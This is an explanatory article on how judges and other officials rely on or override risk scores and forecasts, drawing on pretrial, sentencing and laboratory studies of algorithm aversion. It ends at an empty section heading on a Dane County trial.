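# How officials have treated risk scores and forecasts, and what this shows about trust in machine advice

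## What officials were given, and what counts as trusting it

A decision aid is a tool that gives an official a score, probability, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to the official. Researchers were studying statistical predictions for parole in the 1920s, and weather services have run forecasts on computers since the 1950s. Risk scores for courts and child-welfare offices spread later, and in the 2010s American intelligence agencies began paying for forecasts that would later be scored for accuracy. Officials made the final decision in all of these settings, so there are records of whether they followed the advice of a formula or machine. These records are some of the best evidence available on when officials trust machine advice and whether they trust it for good reasons.

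In the United States, pretrial risk scores go to the judge or magistrate who decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions, or keep them in jail. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known tools, is technically simple. It combines nine factors, mostly about age and criminal history, into scores for the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the weights seem to come from a logistic regression (a standard formula for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome), rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The judge can also consider things the formula leaves out, such as a show of remorse.

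Child-welfare screening scores go to the staff who answer hotline calls about suspected abuse or neglect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener records the allegation and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records about the people in the household to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, not how likely the allegation is to be true. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to send an investigator.

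In an aggregated geopolitical forecast, many people each put a probability on a precisely worded question, and a formula combines their answers into one number. The Good Judgment Project, a research effort funded by the US government, and the public tournament that followed it both worked this way. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes one of the tournament's forecasts, a 54% chance that the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The intended readers are intelligence analysts and the policymakers they brief, who decide whether and how to respond.

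In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from measurements of the present atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate temperature, wind, pressure and rain at points on a grid, hours or days ahead. A forecaster at a weather service reads the output, often from several models, and decides what forecast or warning to issue. An emergency manager may then have to decide whether to evacuate a town based on that forecast or warning.

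### Adoption, reliance and trust

Adoption is an organisation's decision to install or fund a tool, whether or not anyone acts on it. Reliance is how much the tool's output changes a decision. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Deference is following the tool without weighing its output against other information. Warranted trust is reliance that matches the tool's accuracy for the decision at hand.

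Judges can work in a court that has bought a risk tool, and mostly agree with its recommendations, without trusting it. Suppose the tool recommends release for 80% of defendants, and a judge who has never opened the report also releases 80%, for unrelated reasons. The two will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. An auditor who measured trust by counting agreements would conclude that the judge trusted the tool a fair amount, even though it had no effect on the judge's decisions.

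An official relies on an output if a different output would have changed the decision. Psychologists measure reliance in the laboratory as "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves their estimate after seeing the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. An analyst who starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 80% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25.

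A clerk may see a form with the tool's recommendation already filled in and click "accept". By the counterfactual test the reliance is complete, since a different default would have produced a different decision. It is also deference, because the clerk weighed nothing. Yet the clerk may have no opinion of the tool, and may not know that there is one. Even if the tool is excellent, the clerk's trust probably shouldn't count as warranted, because the clerk would have accepted a bad default just as readily and the good match is luck. So "matches" has to mean that reliance would fall if accuracy fell. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, similarly argues that use or delegation alone does not show that reliance is well judged.

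When a judge reads the score but ignores it, that is adoption without reliance. It is also an override if the judge's decision differs from the recommendation, but not if the two happen to match. A judge can override the tool and rely on it at the same time. For example, a judge might plan to release a defendant outright, see a recommendation to detain, and settle on release with weekly check-ins.

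Something close to the indifferent judge turned up in a large field experiment on university admissions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy that nonetheless put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective American university, they randomised which model's score the admissions officer saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed a lot. The university had adopted the tool, and its officers' final decisions barely moved with it. (The officers may still have used the scores to choose which files to read first, which was part of the purpose. Admission rates would not reveal that.)

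A count of overrides can mislead badly when a forecaster is correcting a known bias. Suppose a weather model runs two degrees too warm in one valley on clear nights. When the model gives 3°C the forecaster issues 1°C, and when it gives 8°C the forecaster issues 6°C. This counts as an override every clear night, even though each degree of change in the model moves the forecast by a full degree. The forecaster relies on the model about as heavily as anyone could but does not defer to it, and that trust is warranted. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a laboratory parallel in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, when they asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Only 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

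Researchers often define good reliance case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling the two kinds of advice apart and acting accordingly. This definition is hard to apply to officials because most of their aids give probabilities, and a 70% forecast is not incorrect just because the event doesn't happen. One can only judge such a tool over many cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a distinction that is useful for officials, between following recommendations too often or too rarely overall and failing to recognize which ones to follow.

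### How to score a tool

A track record is a set of past predictions scored against what happened, with a baseline for comparison. Four measures come up often, and they are used to answer different questions.

A tool is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. Suppose a tool estimates that each of 200 released defendants has a 10% chance of missing court. If 20 of them miss it, the tool is well calibrated at that level. If 40 do, the rate is 20%, twice what the tool estimated.

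AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a tool ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who appeared had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The 5 is higher than all three scores in the other group and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found lower values, from 0.64 to 0.73, for six real pretrial instruments.

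A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Halving every probability it gives leaves the AUC unchanged but ruins the calibration. A tool that gives every defendant the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.5. Which measure matters depends on the decision. A judge choosing which of two defendants to supervise more closely needs the ranking, whereas an emergency manager weighing the cost of an evacuation against a 10% chance of flooding needs that probability to be accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration, so the track record available to judges is mostly about ranking.

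The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Some researchers, Logg and colleagues among them, add the error on "yes" to the error on "no", which doubles every figure.)

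None of these numbers means much without a baseline. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time and useless. Skill deals with this by measuring the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If a forecast that tomorrow will be like today is off by 4 degrees on average, and a weather model is off by 1 degree on average, the model's skill is 100 × (4 − 1) / 4 = 75%.

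Skill can also be negative. Logg and colleagues used three tournament forecasts in their experiment. One gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, which it did not. Another gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, which happened on December 29. The third was the 54% for Britain's exit notice, which came in March 2017. The Brier scores are 0.040, 0.774 and 0.212, with a mean of 0.342. Against a baseline of 50% on everything, that is a skill of 100 × (0.25 − 0.342) / 0.25, or about −37%. Three hard questions are too few to show that the forecasters were worse than a coin toss, especially since one late event accounted for three quarters of the error. But an official who had seen only those three forecasts might well conclude that they were.

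### What psychologists found in the laboratory

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern argument with his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts who weigh up a case in their heads with formulas that combine recorded facts. Across about 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, the formulas did better. A pooled analysis of 136 studies in 2000 put their average advantage at 10%, according to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. The finding has limits because Meehl's problems had a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, as Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Pretrial and child-welfare scores fit that description well. Geopolitical questions fit it only partly, since they have few possible outcomes but there are no data on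 thousands of past events like Brexit.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies on why people don't simply use formulas that predict better than they do. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. The model was more accurate than people in every study, and in a later task about airline passengers, people made nearly twice its error. Even so, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform them, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not put people off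 the human nearly as much.

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then offered everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. This result conflicts with Dietvorst's less than the papers' titles suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's were also mostly willing to use the model before they saw it make one.

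Newer research examines when each tendency appears. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, attributes the difference to whether people think AI is more capable than humans and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first situation and job interviews as an example of the second. This suggests that officials would accept a weather model more readily than a bail score, though the explanation depends on perceptions, and a judge's may differ from a survey participant's.

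In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026), people were less willing when the decision was more important to use an algorithm they could see was better. Bohlen and colleagues confirmed that people choose a model more often if they can adjust its predictions, but showing them how the model worked had no significant effect. Aversion to algorithms may be fading. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found that the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies.

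It is doubtful how much of this applies to officials. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In the work above, the group closest to officials is the 70 American national security professionals in Logg's last experiment, most of them government employees or contractors. They gave little weight to advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people who had received the same algorithmic advice. That result is suggestive, but they were answering an online survey with an iPad as the prize, and one of the four tasks was estimating the stranger's weight. Officials at work use the same tool for years, sometimes without ever learning how a case turned out. They are also accountable for their mistakes, which, according to Irlenbusch, can make experienced workers wary of advice they do not control. And they may not be entirely free to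 reject the advice. A child-welfare screener, for example, can need a supervisor's approval to depart from the score, whatever the screener thinks of algorithms.

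## How often judges depart from pretrial risk scores

American judges are freer than most officials to ignore a decision aid. Nearly all the places that have introduced pretrial risk scores offer them as advice that judges generally don't have to follow, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND Corporation report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024). Judges have often rejected the recommendations, and in some places they have done so more often than not.

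### From nine facts to a recommendation

Before a defendant's first hearing, the pretrial officer preparing the case fills in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from criminal records. Its nine factors are the defendant's age; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was already pending; any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes; any earlier sentence to jail or prison; and any missed court dates, with those in the last two years entered separately from older ones. The developers calculated hundreds of effect sizes from state and federal court data and kept the factors with the strongest average link to bad outcomes (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021, *The Intuitive-Override Model*).

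Each factor carries a whole number of points, which differs for the three outcomes the PSA predicts: missing court, any new arrest and a new arrest for violence. For missing court, a pending charge, an earlier conviction and a missed date more than two years ago each add 1 point. One missed date in the last two years adds 2, and two or more add 4. A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed date therefore has 4 of a possible 7 points, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

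A risk score is only a prediction, and the recommendation comes from a separate table that officials call a decision-making framework. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) describes the framework for Virginia's pretrial tool, which combines the defendant's risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Two people with the same score can therefore get different recommendations if they face different charges. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which court data can't determine.

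Pretrial risk scores predict better than chance but are not reliable about any one person. A 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which included the PSA, reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when only one of two defendants has the predicted outcome, an instrument ranks the other as riskier about 27% to 36% of the time, counting ties as half. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that arrests and convictions are a poor record of crime, because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on how heavily an area is policed. They put more confidence in studies that use missed court dates. A judge can therefore reasonably doubt a particular score, though the judge's own guess may be worse.

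Pretrial officers can also change the result before a judge sees it, and statistics on judges' overrides don't include those changes. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override the tool's recommendation by giving the court a written reason. Officers also described informal ways of shifting the result that may leave no record. For example, Virginia's tool counts defendants as employed if they work 20 hours a week, and one officer said he counted work even if the person paid no tax on it. A stricter colleague might score the same defendant as unemployed. The statistics also omit defendants who reach the judge with no score because the jail never arranged the interview. A judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

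### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, but for decades its courts used the scores inconsistently. In 2011, after ten years of substantial growth in the number of people behind bars, the legislature made the score a mandatory part of every bail decision. It also made immediate release without a secured bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which meant they did not have to put up money first. The state's own tool at the time gave 0 to 24 points, and the Minneapolis Fed lists its cut-offs as 0–5 for low risk, 6–13 for moderate and 14–24 for high. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, notes that judges could still depart from the default if they gave a reason.

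The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports. The share released at all, with or without bail, rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) for the American Constitution Society. Most of the people whom judges newly excused from bail would therefore probably have paid it and gone home anyway. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points.

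Even the small gain did not last. Within a couple of years the release rate had fallen below its level before the reform. Release without bail held up better, but by the start of 2016 it had lost more than half of its initial rise. Stevenson's explanation was that judges "were going back to their prior ways." That describes a return to habit, and there is no sign in these figures that judges had learned something bad about the scores' accuracy. (The erosion may have other causes too. Kentucky stopped using the 24-point formula in July 2013, for example, so judges were not responding to the same scores throughout.)

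Kentucky's default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, but the median judge granted this to only 37% of them, an override rate of 63%. The share who stayed in jail was lower than 63%, because setting an affordable bail also counted as an override, and many defendants given such bail paid it and were released. Judges varied widely, with some following the default for more than 70% of these defendants and others almost never following it.

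Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' incentives explain part of this. Kentucky elects the circuit judges who try felonies. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they are unlikely to notice a harmless person in jail. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and the state's jail population fell sharply when it brought in a risk tool under two governors who favoured reform. The comparison is suggestive at best, since New Jersey rewrote its bail rules at the same time. Albright found that Kentucky's recommendations did make judges more lenient in borderline cases, even when the scores gave them no new information.

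Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), first reported that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default for moderate-risk defendants more often when they were Black than when they were white. Articles on risk assessment often repeat this finding. Both groups' scores were in the same band, so the score alone can't explain the difference.

Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) describes a study of New York City's pretrial tool. The tool rated Black, Hispanic and white defendants as about equally likely to return to court, and recommended release for 87%, 88% and 85% of them, respectively. But in violent felony cases, judges released 26% of Black defendants on a simple promise to return, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. Some of this difference could reflect the charges, since "violent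 felony" is a broad category.

### Virginia's sentencing worksheet

Virginia gave its judges a risk score to use at sentencing rather than before trial. The state had lengthened sentences for violent crime and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms. The legislature worried about overcrowding and asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Virginia adopted the tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, statewide in 2002.

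It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Diversion means probation or another community sentence, though for someone facing prison it can also mean a shorter stay in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the diversion rate could have risen by up to a quarter if judges had followed the tool. Instead, the rate fell from 34% to 33%, and the share of eligible offenders whom judges locked up rose from 81% to 82%. The two rates add up to more than 100% because a short jail term can count as a diversion. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest about 20%, and the most lenient almost 70%. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found in the 2016 records that a similar share of the low-risk group, 42%, received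 an alternative sentence.

It would be generous to call that 42% compliance. Judges were already diverting 34% of eligible offenders before they had the tool.

A flat total doesn't prove that the tool had no effect, because judges could have diverted more people with low scores and fewer with high ones. The tool seems to have had some influence at first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 follow-up study of Virginia found that the recommendations affected sentences less over time. In both states with several years of data, judges came to rely on the tool less, which is evidence against the common worry that officials gradually stop thinking and let the machine decide.

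The 2024 paper also found that offenders' age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the advice. The first three went with lighter sentences than the tool advised, and being Black went with longer ones. Young people reoffend more, so a formula counts youth against them, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may still fully accept that he or she is more likely to reoffend.

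Garrett and Monahan also surveyed Virginia's judges. A strong majority agreed in principle that the risk of reoffending should count when they sentence eligible offenders, but a sizeable minority were very uncomfortable with how the state used these predictions. One judge described paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges were not fully aware that the tool was available, and Virginia offered them almost no training in it.

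A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison and jail. If so, many overrides reflect a local shortage of treatment places and aren't evidence about trust, because a judge who believes a low score still can't send someone to a programme that doesn't exist. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this explains much, since diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties. Both findings could be true, because a populous county can have several programmes and still not have enough room in them.

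### Differences between judges

Few judges in a court may override the tool at close to the average rate. When the tool recommended release, Anwar and colleagues found that 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area all helped to predict which judges would follow the tool, but half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe. For a defendant with a low score, which judge hears the case may matter more than the score.

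The judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet the recidivism rate was no different between the two groups. The rate covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people who stayed in jail, which gave the stricter judges an advantage. If the two groups of judges handled similar defendants, the extra detention did not measurably improve safety.

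This is good evidence for releasing more people, but weaker evidence that the judges who followed the tool trusted it. Anwar and colleagues measured how often judges released people whom the tool recommended for release, so the differences between judges may mostly reflect differences in leniency that existed long before judges had scores.

Evidence is mixed on whether following the tools reduces racial disparities. In the RAND data, disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. A 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Garrett and Monahan, found larger disparities in the Virginia districts where judges relied more on the sentencing tool. One possible reason is that the tools differ in how they score racial groups. Following a tool that recommends leniency at nearly equal rates across groups, as New York's does, will tend to narrow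 a gap that judges have created, but following one that gives a group worse scores can carry that difference into judges' decisions.

Departures are less common in some places. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges with access to the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. These rates do not reliably show where judges trust machine advice more, because the recommendations were for different things, and those in Harris County came from the pretrial services department, whose staff may have influenced them.

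### What an override rate cannot show

A judge who overrides a tool may think the prediction is wrong, or may accept it but disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the "omitted payoff" problem. Researchers see the decision, but not the judge's estimate of the risk or the other things the judge cared about.

Suppose a county's table recommends release for anyone with up to a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested again. Of 100 defendants whom it recommends releasing, 60 have a predicted risk of 10% and 40 have a predicted risk of 25%. Judge Adams believes every one of these predictions, but she thinks 30% is far too high and will release only people below 20%. Judge Baker is happy with the 30% limit but thinks the scores are worthless, so he ignores them and goes by his impression of each defendant. Their decisions might look like this:

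| | Detained, of the 60 at 10% risk | Detained, of the 40 at 25% risk | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| Judge Baker | 24 | 16 | 40% |

Adams and Baker have the same override rate, but Adams relies on the tool completely, since a different score would have changed her decision in any of these cases, while Baker does not rely on it at all. A study showing that the tool was accurate might persuade Baker to use it, but it would not change Adams's override rate because she already believes the scores. To change her decisions, the county would have to persuade her that a 25% risk is worth taking. If the county instead lowered its own limit to 20%, her override rate would drop to zero, even though she would detain the same people.

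When a judge departs from a risk score, it is hard to tell whether the judge doubts the forecast or is weighing something else. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often depart from the tool because they give more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than it does. Perhaps these judges believe that a serious charge predicts trouble better than the formula allows. They may instead think that a mistake about someone accused of armed robbery would be worse than a mistake about a shoplifter, even at the same risk. When DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA, they found them weighing culpability and blameworthiness, which a forecast of missed court dates doesn't measure. Agreement with a score is also hard to interpret. Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports, based on interviews, that some judges cite scores selectively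 to justify punitive decisions.

The pattern of overrides is more informative than the rate. If stricter judges followed the risk scores but used a lower cutoff for detention, the extra people they jailed would be the next riskiest. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by applying their own algorithm to past bail decisions. They found that the extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. However, these judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so they were not rejecting them. They had also met the defendants and may have noticed things that were not in the data.

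## Whether judges' departures from the scores improve decisions

It seems obvious that overriding an accurate tool is a mistake, but the argument needs three premises:

1. The tool predicts misconduct better than the judge does.
2. The judge has no useful information that the tool lacks.
3. The judge's aim is to prevent what the tool predicts.

If all three premises are true, a judge who departs from the score replaces a better prediction with a worse one and gains nothing. If any is false, some overrides may be sensible. A decent AUC doesn't establish even the first premise, because it compares the tool with chance, not with a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that a tool could predict better than judges working alone and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice.

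### Selective labels

Comparing a tool with a judge requires knowing how each one's decisions would turn out. But courts learn whether a defendant would offend before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 offend. The tool also recommends releasing 700 people. The judge released 600 of these people, and 102 of them offended. The judge detained the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have offended.

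The total under the judge is 140. Under the tool, it is 102 plus however many of those 100 detainees would have offended, so the tool does better only if that number is below 38.

With no further information about the 100 people the judge jailed, the tool's misconduct rate could be anything from 15% (102 of 700) to 29% (202 of 700). If they had offended at the same 17% rate as the 600, they would add 17 offenders, for a total of 119, and the tool would easily outperform the judge. But the judge may have jailed them for good reasons that never reached the database, such as a threat to a witness. If 45 of them would have offended, the total is 147 and the judge was right to override the tool.

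Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a simulation to estimate what would have happened if their machine-learning algorithm had chosen whom to jail. Crime could have fallen by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by about 42% with no more crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, as did the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The researchers also modeled the judges' decisions, and the results suggested that judges were reacting to noise as though it were informative.

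This is good evidence for the first premise, though the figures come from a simulated policy, not real overrides. Few courts have an algorithm like this one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use for this kind of prediction, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Judges and an algorithm at equal release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied overrides directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their 2023 working paper describes a large mid-Atlantic city where 62 bail judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases on average. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

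Judges who release fewer people may see less misconduct simply because they take fewer chances. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest scores. Judge Adams, who believes every score but sets a stricter limit than the county, would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test. The results can differ only if a judge ranks defendants differently from the algorithm, and the ranking that leads to less misconduct is the better one.

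To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the court's rota. Defendants got whichever judge was on duty, so among people arrested at similar times, the assignment was close to random. The researchers could therefore use lenient judges' cases to estimate what strict judges' detainees would have done if released. If one judge releases 98% of the defendants with low scores, the misconduct rate among those released must be close to the rate for all low-scoring defendants, including those a stricter judge would have jailed.

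Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the fitted line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everybody. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs. Without the random assignment, they would have had only best-case and worst-case guesses about detainees, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

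Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. In both the working paper and the journal version, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

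The researchers calculate that releasing everyone would have reduced the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, though the number of incidents would have risen. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom roughly 132 committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have. Detaining 170 people therefore prevented misconduct by about 15 of them, or 9%, compared with 15.9% of those released. These numbers are rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would raise or lower the 15 by 10, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges were jailing the most dangerous defendants.

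The main result doesn't seem to depend much on how the researchers drew their lines. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Replacing the city's simple points system with a machine-learning algorithm like Kleinberg's lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. So in this city, the first premise is true of most judges, even with a fairly crude tool.

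### What the better judges attended to

Judges who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had no more experience on average and were no more likely to have a law degree. The only background that made a statistically significant difference was police work, with former officers about 25 points less likely to be in the better group. (The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so this group contains every judge whom the researchers could not place below the algorithm with at least 90% confidence. Some of its members probably did worse than the algorithm too.)

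The researchers then built models that predicted judges' release decisions using only information available to the algorithm. The models for the two groups performed almost identically. But the better judges' real decisions led to less misconduct than the decisions their model predicted, while the other judges' real decisions led to more. Both groups were also using other information, which improved only the better judges' decisions.

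Some of that information was in the report on each defendant. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, for example that a defendant threatened the community, although these did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted strongly to unrelated cases. When a judge's shift included someone accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge had usually released the accused, so the case was almost no help in judging the next defendant.

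In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, and less to demographic facts, especially race. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it fits the court records. The better judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 percentage points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges used money bail more.

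Those conditions may have changed what defendants did, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a judge sends a defendant to drug treatment and the defendant then turns up in court, the override may have been a good decision because the treatment helped, even if the judge predicted no better than anyone else.

So the second premise is false as stated, since judges often have information that the tool doesn't use. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that most judges can't use this information well enough to outperform the tool. That claim supports a ban on overrides only if nobody can tell in advance which judges are among the 10% who do outperform it. Angelova and colleagues do not think one policy on overrides will suit every court.

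### What judges are trying to achieve

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city were supposed to have the same aim as the algorithm. The law required them to release most defendants and to consider a fact about a case only if it bore on the risk of misconduct. The same comparison would show much less at sentencing, where a judge may also consider what an offender deserves.

Judges may have had other aims, so the researchers checked several. The weaker judges don't seem to have been tolerating missed court dates in order to prevent violence, since results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm,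 but these tended to be the more accurate judges. Favouring particular defendants also didn't explain the results, since at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and severity of charge.

None of these checks measures a judge's wish to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Since the tool was no more accurate before the vote, these judges were probably thinking about how a bad release would look. Albright suggests a similar motive for following lenient advice. Her results are consistent with judges being held less responsible for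 mistakes when they follow a recommendation.

Even a judge who cares only about preventing misconduct needs more than a risk score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not how intervening would change that. Cash bail might stop one defendant from offending, have no effect on another and make a third more likely to offend.

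Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court. The first forgets appointments, and regular phone calls from a pretrial officer would cut his risk to 10%. The second has decided to leave the state, and calls wouldn't change her risk. A judge who fully agrees with both scores could order the calls only for him. If the county's table recommends the same conditions for everyone at 30%, one of those decisions will count as an override.

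Predicting misconduct is only part of preventing it, so the third premise is weaker than it looks, even where the law gives judges a single aim.

### The Dane County trial

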